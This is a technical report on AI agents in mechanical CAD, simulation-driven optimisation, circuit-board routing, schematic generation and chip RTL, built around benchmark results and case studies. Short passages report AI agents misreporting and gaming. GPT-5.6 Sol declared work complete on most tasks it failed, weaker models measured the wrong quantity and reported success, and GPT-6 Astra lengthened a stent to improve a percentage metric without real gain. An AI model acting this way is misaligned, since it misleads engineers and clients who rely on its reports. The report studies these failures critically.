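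Part of the rise up to July came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave each one up to 24 hours per project and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including FreeCAD and Blender, which it could operate through screenshots and mouse clicks. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. This helped because agents tended to overrate their own work. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. $150 is not far below the median fee that the human freelancers earned.

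Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, which is not the model's highest setting. Anthropic's page does not state the budget per project or describe the harness, and it refers readers to the system card for the method. Those conditions could account for some of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%, since the July tests showed how much extra budget and a critic can help.

All of these rates cover the full range of work, from advertisements to floor plans. Neither the July results nor Anthropic's table gives a separate rate for 3D and CAD work, so 41.3% is not a success rate for mechanical design. Much of the 3D work is also judged partly on appearance, and clients rarely need the designed objects to carry a load.

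One of the CAD projects began with a photograph of an engagement ring and a table of its specifications. The client wanted the rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends, and asked for a new 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but on closer inspection the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded shape. The Center for AI Safety said that a client would not accept this ring, or either of the other two Fable 5 deliverables it showed, as finished work.

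On the RLI, agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time for a project increased, whereas in software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI models. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A CAD manager therefore cannot sort jobs for AI by their estimated hours. A long job with many repeated, fully dimensioned features may suit an agent better than a short one that depends on a delicate fit.

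### Why the automated judge was too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. The judge opens the professional's files and the AI system's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI system's work. The researchers adjusted its pass mark on four older systems until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

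The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track relative progress. But a company that relied on its absolute figures would have overestimated GPT-5.5's acceptance rate by a factor of almost three.

The researchers explain that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open a CAD or 3D file in the right program, rotate the object, find the faults and think like the client. Current agents are weak at operating such programs. In a project for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge would have had to open the model and look at the geometry to discover this.

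The pass mark depended on appearance being a good guide to quality, which probably also stopped being true with the newer AI models. Older systems often produced work that looked bad and was bad. Once a system can produce a convincing picture of a poor CAD model, a judge that relies on pictures will overrate the work, and the error grows as the pictures improve.

### What an engineer can hand over

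For the storeroom sensor, an engineer could reasonably ask a current agent to model a plain lid with every dimension specified, or to change a wall from 2 to 3 mm in an existing CAD program. The engineer would still have to check the result by measuring it and rebuilding it with a few different dimensions. This is the second rung of the ladder, a step completed under review, and current agents reach it mainly on single parts of moderate complexity.

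An agent is much less likely to succeed with a request for "a case that is easy to open", because it has to choose the dimensions as well as draw them. Moving the battery compartment while keeping every clearance is also risky, because the result may look right but have lost a relation that the original designer built into the model. Designing the catch that holds the lid to the base is the least likely to succeed, because the catch works only if both parts fit and the plastic bends by the right amount.

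Some of these limits may already be out of date. The strongest published results on lasting parametric models come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's rate on paid projects. Testing the November models on threads, gear trains and designers' spoken edits would show how much of that progress carries over to mechanical function.

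## Can AI find a design that works physically?

An agent can model the catch on the sensor's lid with perfect geometry, but the real catch may still snap the first time someone opens the case. To choose a catch that works, a designer has to know how far the plastic bends, how much stress that causes and whether a mould can form the shape. Simulation software can calculate much of this, and algorithms, learned models and language-model agents can use the results to search for a better design.

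### How simulation predicts what a part will do

Finite element analysis, the usual method for solid parts, replaces the part with a mesh of small blocks that meet at shared points, or nodes. Each block acts like a spring. Its shape and material determine how much force it takes to move its corners. The software combines all the blocks into one large system of equations:

K u = F

F lists the forces on the nodes, u lists their unknown movements, and K holds the stiffness of the whole mesh. The software uses the movements to calculate how much each block stretches (strain) and the internal force per unit area (stress). The engineer then compares the stress with what the material can bear. Heat calculations work similarly, with temperatures in place of movements and heat flows in place of forces.

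Smaller blocks give a more accurate answer but take longer to solve. *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system in which language models set up such simulations, solved three problems that have exact answers. The error fell with the square of the block width, so halving the width cut the error to about a quarter. This confirms that the software solves its equations correctly, but smaller blocks will not help if the engineer simulates the case landing flat when it actually lands on a corner.

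Simulation takes much longer when a material bends permanently or parts touch, because the stiffness changes as the part moves and the software has to advance in small steps. One of these simulations can take hours, so a designer may have time for only a few dozen.

### Letting an algorithm place the material

Topology optimisation starts with the space a part may occupy and decides where to put material. In the common density method, each block e has a density xₑ, from almost 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). The usual aim is the stiffest part that a given amount of material allows:

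minimise C = Fᵀu

subject to K(x)u = F, Σ xₑvₑ ≤ V, and 0.001 ≤ xₑ ≤ 1

C is the compliance, the sum of each force multiplied by the movement of its node. If a load of 100 N pushes a bracket down by 0.5 mm, the compliance is 50 N·mm, and a stiffer bracket has a lower value. vₑ is the volume of a block and V is the volume of material allowed. Without that limit, the stiffest design would fill the whole space.

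A factory cannot easily make half-solid aluminium, so the method makes intermediate densities unattractive. It multiplies a block's stiffness by xₑ³. A block at half density then uses half the material but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Give every block the same density, so that the total volume meets the limit.
2. Run a finite element simulation to find the movements u.
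3. Calculate how much the compliance would fall if each block became slightly denser. This benefit is 3xₑ² uₑᵀk₀uₑ, where uₑ holds the movements of the block's corners and k₀ is the stiffness of a solid block.
4. Average each benefit with those of nearby blocks, to prevent a checkerboard of solid and empty blocks.
5. Divide the benefit per unit of volume by a threshold, and multiply the density by the square root of the result. A block at 1.44 times the threshold becomes 20% denser, and one at 0.81 times the threshold becomes 10% less dense. The software caps these changes and adjusts the threshold until the total volume meets the limit.
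6. Return to step 2, and stop when the densities barely change.

The loop does not learn from earlier designs. It accounts for only the loads in F, so if the engineer leaves out a sideways load, the algorithm may remove the material that would have carried it.

### NASA's tested brackets

Commercial generative design software adds manufacturing rules to topology optimisation and produces several finished CAD models. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, used Autodesk's version to design a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg optical assembly, survive a parachute shock of 10 times gravity and have natural frequencies above 100 Hz. Its target mass was 0.2 kg.

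An engineer marked the surfaces to keep and the regions to leave clear, including the light path and room for the bolts. The engineer also entered the loads, the material, the manufacturing process and the goal of maximum stiffness. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) calls the software AI, but the key technology it describes is topology optimisation.

A designer and a structural analyst also worked on the bracket for two days. The last of their four designs met the requirements but was not practical to make. One engineer spent half an hour preparing the software, which then took about an hour. Its designs had natural frequencies of 740 and 885 Hz per kilogram, compared with 240 for the humans' third design. The developer of the process made this comparison, which covers only one bracket, and the 90 minutes exclude the later checks. McClelland's *Evolved Structures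 Guide for GSFC Applications* gives a more realistic figure of as little as a day for an experienced user to design and validate a simple part.

NASA had the brackets made and tested them. In three vibration tests, the lowest natural frequency was within 3% of the prediction. The simulation was much worse at predicting strength. Brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% higher than predicted, probably because the engineers had judged strength by the stress at a single point. A machined bracket was also stronger than the 3D-printed ones, although the simulation had predicted the opposite. McClelland suggests that the data for the printed metals, taken from manufacturers' data sheets, were less accurate.

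Goddard applied the process to 20 other parts. By March 2024, missions such as Dragonfly, which will explore Saturn's moon Titan, planned to use it, according to *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024). McClelland told Create Digital that engineers still have to validate each part with simulations and vibration tests (*How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*).

### Rocket engines from encoded engineering rules

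LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, generates rocket engines with software called Noyron. A user specifies the performance, and Noyron produces a design ready for 3D printing. According to TCT Magazine, Noyron encodes physics, engineering logic and manufacturing constraints, so it seems closer to a very elaborate parametric model than to a chatbot. People made many of the design decisions when they wrote its rules, although news reports say that Noyron designed the engines without direct human input.

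The engines Noyron designed have run in tests. The first, which burns kerosene and liquid oxygen, produced its intended 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust in June 2024, as reported in *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*. AEL, which operates the British test site, confirms the thrust and a long burn in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*. LEAP 71 later fired two 20 kN methane engines, one with a conventional bell nozzle and one with an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike.

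The methane engines went from specification to ignition in under three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. That excludes the time people had already spent developing Noyron. Temperatures and pressures stayed within the expected ranges, but startup and shutdown, especially of the aerospike, still needed work. LEAP 71 planned to add an improved ignition system.

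A successful firing shows that an engine ignites, holds together and delivers its thrust. An engine for a launch vehicle must also survive the vibration of flight, and a reusable one must do so repeatedly. In March 2026, LEAP 71's customer Aspire Space (2026) announced that a 200 kN aerospike engine had been printed and was scheduled for a first firing later that year.

### Learning to predict the simulator

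A neural surrogate is a network trained to imitate a simulator. Engineers simulate many versions of a part and train the network to predict the stress, temperature or airflow from the shape. It can then assess a new design in a fraction of a second, but producing the training data can take a lot of computing. If one simulation takes two hours, 1,000 training examples need 2,000 hours of computing, or 20 hours on 100 processors. That much computing makes sense for a company that will explore thousands of similar shapes, but not for an engineer who needs one bracket.

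A surrogate can also fail badly outside the range of its training data. Suppose it learns how far a flat plastic wall bends under a fixed load, from walls 2, 3 and 4 mm thick. Bending is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, so if the 2 mm wall bends by 1 mm, the others bend by about 0.30 and 0.13 mm. A quadratic curve fits all three points exactly, but it predicts about 2.2 mm of bending for a 1 mm wall, while this cube rule gives 8 mm. A neural network fits more complicated curves but has the same problem, because its data includes no thinner walls. An optimiser makes this worse, since it looks for designs with unusually good predictions, and some of those predictions are wrong.

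Engineers therefore run the full simulator on the most promising designs, and they can add the results to the training data. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of electric motors that combined a surrogate with finite element analysis in this way. The study's agents found better designs than a search that used only finite element analysis on the same budget.

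### Agents that simulate and revise

Language-model agents can set up simulations on their own. *VFEAgent* (2026) says that early systems automated single stages such as meshing, while newer ones run the whole chain from geometry to analysis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) reports that OpenFOAMGPT 2.0, a fluid dynamics system, completed all of its more than 450 test cases from plain-language requests. These agents save engineers much tedious work, but completing a simulation does not improve the design.

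In November 2026, Starostina and colleagues tested whether an agent could take that next step. They gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. As a balloon expands the stent, strain concentrates in the bends of its zigzag struts and can damage them. The agent had to lower this strain without adding metal, narrowing the opening or making the stent shorten more as it expands.

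The agent could change about 1,650 dimensions in the CAD model, but was limited to 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. In each round, it proposed up to three designs and predicted their results. Separate software built the CAD models, meshed them and ran the simulations. The agent then received the strain in every bend and wrote its own code to study the details.

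The agent lowered the main strain score by 32%, for $19 in language-model fees. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design changes the score by about 2.5% at most, so variation in the mesh doesn't explain the gain. Three quarters of the gain came from the first round, when the agent compared three different concepts. For comparison, the researchers allowed 15 simulations for Tosca, an industrial optimiser that improves a part by shifting points on its surface.

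| Method | Main strain score | Most strained element |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original design | −10% | +5% |
| Tosca, from an early GPT-6 Astra design | −20% | −17% |

Tosca refined the shape well once the agent had corrected the proportions, so the two methods could work together. The researchers used Tosca's standard settings and say an expert might well get better results with it. On Tosca's own example, a plate with a hole, Tosca cut the peak stress by 36%, while three runs with Claude Fable 5.2 cut it by 46 to 47%. On a single bend with only four adjustable dimensions, a conventional statistical optimiser was competitive with the language models. The agent's advantage therefore seems largest when a part has many dimensions and each simulation takes a lot of computation.

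To check whether the agent used the results, the researchers swapped the strains between bends in the data they gave it. The agent then predicted high strain in the wrong places and no longer aimed its changes at the bends that needed them. Some of its ideas also came from general knowledge. In an early trial without the strains of individual bends, its first proposal was still the same kind of change, though only about half as large.

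The two-hour simulation left out material damage and the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. A colleague ran an earlier GPT-6 Astra design through a fuller simulation, which took 39 hours. The improvement in strain shrank from 25% to 14%. Damage at the worst spot fell by 63%, but damage spread through more of the metal, and squeezing the stent took about 16% more force. Nobody has built and tested the new stent.

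People had also chosen the objective, set up the simulation and written the code that defined which dimensions the agent could change. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra sometimes lengthened the stent, which reduced its shortening as a percentage without any real improvement, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres. In a separate test, some weaker models set up simulations that measured the wrong thing and reported success.

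### How often agents meet a specification

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced EngDesign, the first broad test of this ability. Its 101 tasks cover nine fields: structures, mechanical systems, robotics, control, signal processing, operating systems, computer architecture, digital hardware and analog chips. In a typical task, the AI designs a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature. Many different designs can be correct, so software simulates or otherwise tests each one against every requirement.

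OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, passed 34.4% of the tasks on average, with pass rates of 24% in mechanical systems and 31% in structures. On a subset of 71 tasks, Guo and colleagues also gave models their scores and error logs and let them try again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks. Designs failed mostly because the models lacked engineering knowledge or broke a stated limit. Arithmetic errors were much less common.

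Further attempts bring diminishing returns. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gives agents a working design to improve using feedback from simulators and other automatic checks. Its 47 tasks include making a beam as stiff as possible with a limited volume of material. The chance of an improvement was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so it was about half as high on the 20th attempt as on the 10th. The improvements also got smaller.

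Newer models do better but still fail on difficult specifications. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) tested agents on 26 devices that guide or filter light, most of them on chips. One task is to separate four wavelengths with tiny heater-tuned rings. Stronger heating may improve the separation but use more power and disturb neighbouring rings. To pass, a design has to satisfy all the physical constraints and reach at least 95% of every performance target.

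In these tests, published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two designs met the targets. It passed five of the 26 tasks overall (19.2%), a score that two other models matched and none beat. The experts' designs for the open-ended tasks had to be valid but did not have to meet the targets, so it is unclear how many tasks a human engineer would pass on the same budget. The stent agent also had an easier kind of goal, since it only had to improve on an existing design.

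Agents do even worse when they also have to operate the engineering software. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven models in 26 professional programs. Of 231 attempts to optimise a design, 169 scored zero and 9 earned full marks. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work complete in 87% of the tasks it failed in these tests. In one failed run that Gao and colleagues examined, an agent entered a load as a pressure instead of a force. On a 50 mm² surface, that mistake turns 10 N into 500 N. The simulation still runs and produces a plausible stress plot, so an engineer has to check the inputs as well as the result.

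## Can AI design a circuit board?

AI systems can now route most small circuit boards without rule violations and draft correct schematics for many simple devices. In one demonstration, software laid out most of a working computer. Engineers still decide what the circuit should do, set its electrical limits and correct the result. Fast, dense or high-power boards require much more of this work.

After choosing components, drawing the schematic, placing the parts and routing the tracks, an engineer still has to check signals, power and heat, which a design rules check does not cover. Suppose a copper track 100 mm long, 0.25 mm wide and the usual 0.035 mm thick carries 2 amps. Its resistance is about 0.2 ohms, so it loses 0.4 volts and gives off 0.8 watts of heat. A 3.3-volt chip at the far end gets only 2.9 volts and may fail, even though the track's width and spacing pass the design rules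 check. The storeroom sensor draws so little current that the same track would work.

### Placement and routing as a search

Thirty parts that can each face four ways can be oriented in about 10¹⁸ combinations, even if their positions are fixed. A placement program also has to respect the board's outline, areas that must stay clear, the positions of connectors and the different spacing rules listed in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026). Programs often compare arrangements by the estimated length of their connections, since short connections leave more room for the others.

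*A double-layer placement algorithm for integrated circuit-based modules on printed circuit board* (2025) describes several systems that search for an arrangement of parts on a board. One uses reinforcement learning for the search and a language model to take the engineer's requests for changes. Another adapts fast placement methods from chip design. A third looks for a matching piece of circuit on an earlier board and reuses its arrangement.

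Routing starts once the parts are in place. A net is a group of pads that the router must join, and a via is a plated hole that carries a track from one copper layer to another. Song, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *PCBWorld*, write the task as an optimisation problem:

minimise λ_w ℓ(s) + λ_v n_via(s)

subject to n_drv(s) = 0

Here s is the routed board, ℓ is the total length of its tracks, n_via is the number of vias and n_drv is the number of design rule violations. The engineer sets the two weights. If they are 0.05 per via and 0.001 per millimetre of track, the best solution uses up to 50 mm of extra track to avoid one via. The formula leaves out voltage loss and heat, so its best solution could still contain the bad 2-amp track.

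The order in which a router draws the connections matters a lot. It may draw a short track through the only gap beside a connector and then have to route ten later tracks another way.

Conventional autorouters build on an algorithm that C. Y. Lee published in 1961. It lays a grid over the board and numbers the free cells by their distance in steps from the starting pad until it reaches the target, then follows the numbers back to the start. This finds a shortest path whenever one exists, but only for one connection at a time. When an earlier track is in the way, a modern router can remove it, draw the new one and try to reroute the old one. According to Song and colleagues, such routers complete much of the routing but rarely finish a complex production board.

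### Learning to route

Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to make these choices. Early versions moved a track one grid cell at a time, which works badly at realistic precision because a board 100 mm square with 0.1 mm cells has a million cells on each layer. In PCBWorld, the network uses KiCad's drawing commands instead. It picks the next point for a track, and KiCad draws the segment, going around obstacles or pushing other tracks aside. After each step, the network receives a reward if the board has improved.

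Training also needs many boards, and companies rarely publish theirs, so the same group at LG AI Research generated 100,000 artificial ones. Their software, described in *CADET* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), adds one pad at a time and keeps it only if KiCad can connect it without a violation. Each finished board therefore comes with a recorded solution. A small network first learned to copy these solutions and then improved through reinforcement learning.

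In November 2026, the group reported results on 141 real boards with 31 to 100 pads each. A board counted as a success only if the router made every connection without a rule violation. The network succeeded on 67.2% of the boards, compared with 65.6% for the open-source autorouter Freerouting and 56.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The network took about 16 seconds per board, while Freerouting took 46 seconds and GPT-6 Astra took more than eight minutes. With three attempts per board, the network's success rate rose to 79.8%, although it used more than twice as many vias as Freerouting. Reinforcement learning without the recorded solutions reached only 38.0%.

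GPT-6 Astra had to steer every step itself in that test, which is probably not the best use of a language model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PCBRouteAgent*, let ordinary algorithms make the first plan and bring in the model only when the plan fails:

1. Software works out which pads to join, starts with the shortest nets and gives each connection a corridor across the board.
2. KiCad's router draws the tracks. If one gets stuck, the software tries other waypoints and detours.
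3. If that fails too, the language model receives pictures of the board and a report of where the track stopped and what may have blocked it.
4. The model changes the order, the corridor or the place where the track switches layers, and the router tries again.

The table shows the share of boards that each system routed completely and without violations. The Freerouting figures for small and medium boards are averages over repeated runs.

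| Router | 99 small boards | 10 medium boards | 10 large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 92.9% | 80% | 10% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.9% | 100% | 40% |

The language model clearly helps, and cheaply. Haiku needed 172 calls, costing $4.77 in total, for all the boards in the test, including 128 artificial ones. When the same model steered every step in PCBWorld, it needed 22,529 calls and routed only 34.3% of the small boards cleanly.

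The result for medium boards is less certain than it looks, because a router that succeeds on 75% of such boards would still complete all ten about 6% of the time. On the large boards, the Opus version made 94.9% of the connections but finished only four of the ten boards. Nine of the ten original human layouts passed the same check.

All of these boards had only two copper layers, and people had already placed the parts. The check also covers geometry more than electrical behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that differential pairs could be ignored even on fully connected boards. These are two tracks that carry opposite versions of one signal and have to run side by side. USB and many other fast connections use them.

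### Project Speedrun

Quilter, a Los Angeles company, tries to include electrical behaviour in the search itself. Its software also uses reinforcement learning. Sergiy Nesterenko, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that it places parts and draws tracks one decision at a time, and learns from whether the result meets electromagnetic, thermal and manufacturing limits. Scoring layouts this way can favour a wider track for the 2-amp supply even when a narrow one is legal. Quilter does not train the software on human layouts, partly because they often contain mistakes and companies keep their best ones secret.

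In December 2025, Quilter announced that its software had laid out a two-board Linux computer. A module holds the processor and memory, and a baseboard holds the connectors for Ethernet, USB, a screen and sound. Together they have 843 components and 5,141 pins. The boards have eight copper layers, and the finest tracks on the module are about 0.05 mm wide.

Quilter based the circuits for both boards on a published reference platform from NXP, which makes the processor, so the project tested layout rather than the ability to invent a circuit. Quilter's changes to the platform included doubling the storage to 32 GB, replacing connectors that had gone out of stock and dropping a Wi-Fi module.

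According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, an electrical engineer, Ben Jordan, prepared the design, set the constraints and submitted the jobs. The software ran for 27 hours, tried many variants in parallel and returned a ranked set of layouts with 98% of the routing complete. Jordan then finished the power areas, added groups of vias and swapped a few footprints, without having to tear out any tracks. Quilter compares this cleanup with quotes from professional layout designers:

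| | Baseboard | Module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted manual layout | 238 hours | 190 hours | 428 hours |
| Human cleanup | 12 hours | 26.5 hours | 38.5 hours |

Both boards worked at first power-up, and the computer booted Debian, a version of Linux. Its memory, network, screen and graphics all worked, and it ran a web browser and games. Neither board needed a second version. This is strong evidence that the layout was sound, because a badly routed memory connection would probably have stopped the computer from starting.

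The saving of 389.5 hours is less certain because it is measured against a quote, which is both an estimate and a price. Nobody timed a second engineer laying out the same boards by hand. The 38.5 hours also cover only the cleanup, and Quilter gives no separate figure for the preparation. If preparation took another 40 hours, the work would have been about five times faster than the quote, not eleven. However, a human contractor would also have needed constraints from the customer.

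The project probably took a week to reach a layout ready for fabrication, as *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer* (Nijhawan, 2026) describes. VentureBeat reports that it went from schematic to fabricated boards in that week, but this is unlikely because, by Quilter's own account, the baseboard alone took three days to make and three to assemble, and the finer module took longer.

Cleanup took 5% of the quoted time on the baseboard and 14% on the denser module. Because it needed this cleanup, the project belongs on the second rung of the automation ladder, where AI completes a step under review.

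### Writing a schematic as code

Language models have made more difference to the schematic, because an engineer can write a circuit as a program. This example uses SKiDL, a Python library for circuits:

```python
from skidl import *

supply = Net("3V3")
data = Net("SDA")
pullup = Part("Device", "R", value="4.7k",
              footprint="Resistor_SMD:R_0603_1608Metric")

supply += pullup[1]
data += pullup[2]

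generate_netlist()
```

The program creates two nets, the 3.3-volt supply and the data line between the humidity sensor and the processor, and joins them through a 4,700-ohm resistor. Chips on this type of line can pull the voltage down but not up, so they need the resistor to communicate reliably. A basic electrical rules check does not detect a missing resistor. The model has to get this requirement from elsewhere, usually the datasheet, which is the manufacturer's description of a component.

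*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows an engineer's steps. The model searches KiCad's library for a suitable part, such as a voltage regulator. A second tool reads the datasheet, both as text and as page images, and summarises what each pin does and which supporting parts the component needs. The model then writes the circuit as code. Software runs the code and the electrical rules check, and in a separate call the model reviews the circuit against the request and the datasheets. Any faults go back for repair.

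King and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks, from a simple filter to a vehicle tracker. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it matched a reference circuit on the first attempt 90% of the time, ranging from 100% for the simplest tasks to 72% for the hardest. One of the hardest tasks was a long-range radio sensor node with 32 components, much like the storeroom sensor, and the system got it right in all five attempts. It succeeded in only one of five attempts at a smaller sensor board that communicates over both USB and CAN, a wiring standard common in cars.

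These tasks specified more than a customer's request would, including the names of the external connections and often the main components. The scoring was strict, however. An expert reviewed 400 results from four models, found no wrong circuits among those the software had accepted, and judged that ten of the rejected ones worked.

The expert found 115 circuits that did not work, and many had more than one fault:

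| Fault | Share of failed circuits |
|---|---|
| Missing, unnecessary or wrong type of supporting part | 59% |
| Wrong connection between parts of the circuit | 40% |
| Wrong value, such as a resistor of the wrong size | 34% |
| Wrong arrangement around a component | 27% |
| Wrong setting of a configurable component | 23% |

Most of the failed designs had a sensible overall structure, so an engineer reviewing one should spend less time on the block diagram and more on the small parts around each chip.

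*PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and replaced the reference circuit with a checker. The checker applies electrical rules, compares each pin's role with the datasheet and looks for known patterns, such as the core of a voltage converter. If a circuit fails, the checker returns the pin that caused the problem to the model, which can try again up to three times. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of 62 tasks written by the researchers and 79.3% of 165 tasks taken from open-source schematics.

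The true rates are probably somewhat lower. Senior engineers who judged a sample without knowing the checker's results rejected 6.7% of the circuits it had passed. Subtracting these would lower the first result to about 87%.

Without datasheet information, the success rate of a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, on the hard tasks fell from 47.1% to 2.0%. Zou and colleagues also took one generated schematic, for a 5,000-watt power converter, as far as a physical prototype. Their system produced only the schematic, and the board layout and fabrication were done by other means.

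Models did far worse on a third test, *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026). It collected 300 real projects and 2,914 datasheets, asked models to design the whole circuit for each one of the projects, then checked the connections and simulated the circuit's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of six models, passed an average of 77.7% of the connection checks and 67.9% of the simulation checks, but produced a fully correct design only 8.15% of the time.

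If a model gets each connection right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it will get a board with 50 connections entirely right less than 8% of the time. In this test, models did well on pins with familiar names, such as the clock and data lines, and badly on pins that can serve several functions or that repeat the same ground connection. Qiu and colleagues used a fixed sequence of steps, while the two more successful systems sent errors back to the model for repair. That difference, along with newer models and easier tasks, probably explains much of the gap. None of the three tests included GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2.

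### What companies sell

Commercial products cover different parts of this work. Quilter lays out a board from a finished schematic and charges by the pin, at roughly the price of a human layout designer. Flux, a browser-based design program, has a chat assistant that helps users build a schematic. Cadence, a large EDA company, announced Allegro X AI in 2023 to automate component placement and the layout of power areas and critical tracks.

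Buyers have little independent evidence for comparing these products. The routing tests above used open-source routers and research systems, so they do not show how Quilter, Flux or Cadence would perform on the same boards. The best evidence for Quilter is the company's own demonstration. Song and colleagues report that conventional, rule-based routers are still central to commercial suites including Cadence's Allegro X and Altium Designer.

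### Which boards can be automated now

AI is best suited to two-layer boards with slow signals, small currents and fewer than about 100 pads. Once an engineer has placed the parts, current systems can usually route such a board without design-rule violations, and a language model can often draft its schematic. The engineer still has to check the supporting parts and any differential pairs. Project Speedrun showed that dense digital boards are also possible if the engineer starts from a proven circuit and allows days for cleanup.

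Faster signals require more precise routing. A signal travels about 150 mm along a board in a nanosecond. If a memory chip sends 3 billion bits per second on each wire, a track that is 10 mm too long delays its signal by a fifth of a bit. The router therefore has to match the lengths of dozens of tracks while keeping them from interfering with one another. Researchers still develop separate methods for this job, and *Whole-Route Planning of a Memory Bus Between Two BGAs* (2026) presents one. Nesterenko puts the limits of Quilter's software at about 10,000 pins and 10 gigahertz, and says that on the most advanced boards the software does not yet save enough work to justify the cleanup.

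High-power boards need wide copper, paths for heat and safe distances between high and low voltages. An engineer can enter some of these as rules, but a router that minimises track length and vias does not optimise the layout for cooling. The generated schematic for the 5,000-watt converter is encouraging, but it does not show that AI can lay out such a board.

On radio boards, the shape of the copper is part of the circuit. The storeroom sensor can avoid most of this problem by using a ready-made radio module with a built-in antenna, as long as the engineer keeps the area around the antenna free of copper. If the engineer draws the antenna on the board to save money, someone has to simulate it and measure it inside the finished case, because the plastic and the battery change the frequency at which it works best.

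## Can AI write and verify the logic of a chip?

AI agents now write correct RTL for most small modules. In demonstrations, they have built a simple processor and a much larger accelerator with little human help. They still fail at most whole projects in the hardest benchmarks. Agents can also write tests for a design, but many designs that pass all the available tests are still wrong, and a company cannot patch faulty logic after the chip is made.

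### From a sentence to Verilog

Suppose the storeroom sensor gets its own chip, and the specification says: "Raise the wake signal for one clock cycle in every 60." If the clock ticks once a second, this wakes the radio once a minute. A language model might write:

```verilog
module wake_timer (
    input  wire clk,
    input  wire reset,
    output reg  wake
);
    reg [5:0] count;

    always @(posedge clk) begin
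        if (reset) begin
            count <= 0;
            wake  <= 0;
        end else if (count == 59) begin
            count <= 0;
            wake  <= 1;
        end else begin
            count <= count + 1;
            wake  <= 0;
        end
    end
endmodule
```

The first lines name the inputs and the output. `reg [5:0] count` creates a six-bit register, which holds numbers from 0 to 63. The `always` block describes what happens each time the clock signal rises. The `<=` sign sets the value a register takes at that moment, so `count` and `wake` change together. Verilog describes circuits that all work at once, unlike a Python program, which runs line by line.

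A model can easily get the number 59 wrong. The count starts at 0, so it takes 60 cycles to reach 59 and return to 0. If the model writes 60, the code still compiles, but the sensor reports every 61 seconds. If the model makes the register five bits wide, the count never gets past 31, so the radio never wakes.

Engineers look for such errors with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design in simulation and checks the outputs. The correct outputs often come from a reference model, a simpler program that does the same job. For the timer, a line of Python could check whether the number of cycles since the reset is a multiple of 60. The faulty timer's output first differs from this reference in cycle 60, so a testbench that stops after 50 cycles misses the error.

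An agent can use the result to repair its code. Zang and colleagues describe how this method developed. An early system, AutoChip, returned compiler errors to the model, which helps it fix a missing bracket but not a wrong number. VerilogCoder also uses the simulation. It traces a wrong output back through the code to the registers that drive it, then describes the fault in words, such as "wake stayed low in cycle 60".

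The comparison is harder when a specification leaves the timing open. One correct divider may take four cycles and another 30, so a cycle-by-cycle comparison would reject at least one of them. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each result to the input that produced it, regardless of when the result arrives.

Wu and colleagues' agent writes both the RTL and its own reference model, so another risk is that both contain the same mistake. If the agent misreads the timer's specification as requiring a 60-cycle pause between pulses, both versions will repeat every 61 cycles and agree. To catch shared mistakes, they grade both versions against a hidden reference that people have reviewed.

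### From VerilogEval to whole projects

VerilogEval, one of the first widely used benchmarks, now has 156 problems, mostly small single modules. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 63% of them. CVDP (2025) is broader, with 783 problems that include changing existing code, fixing bugs and writing testbenches.

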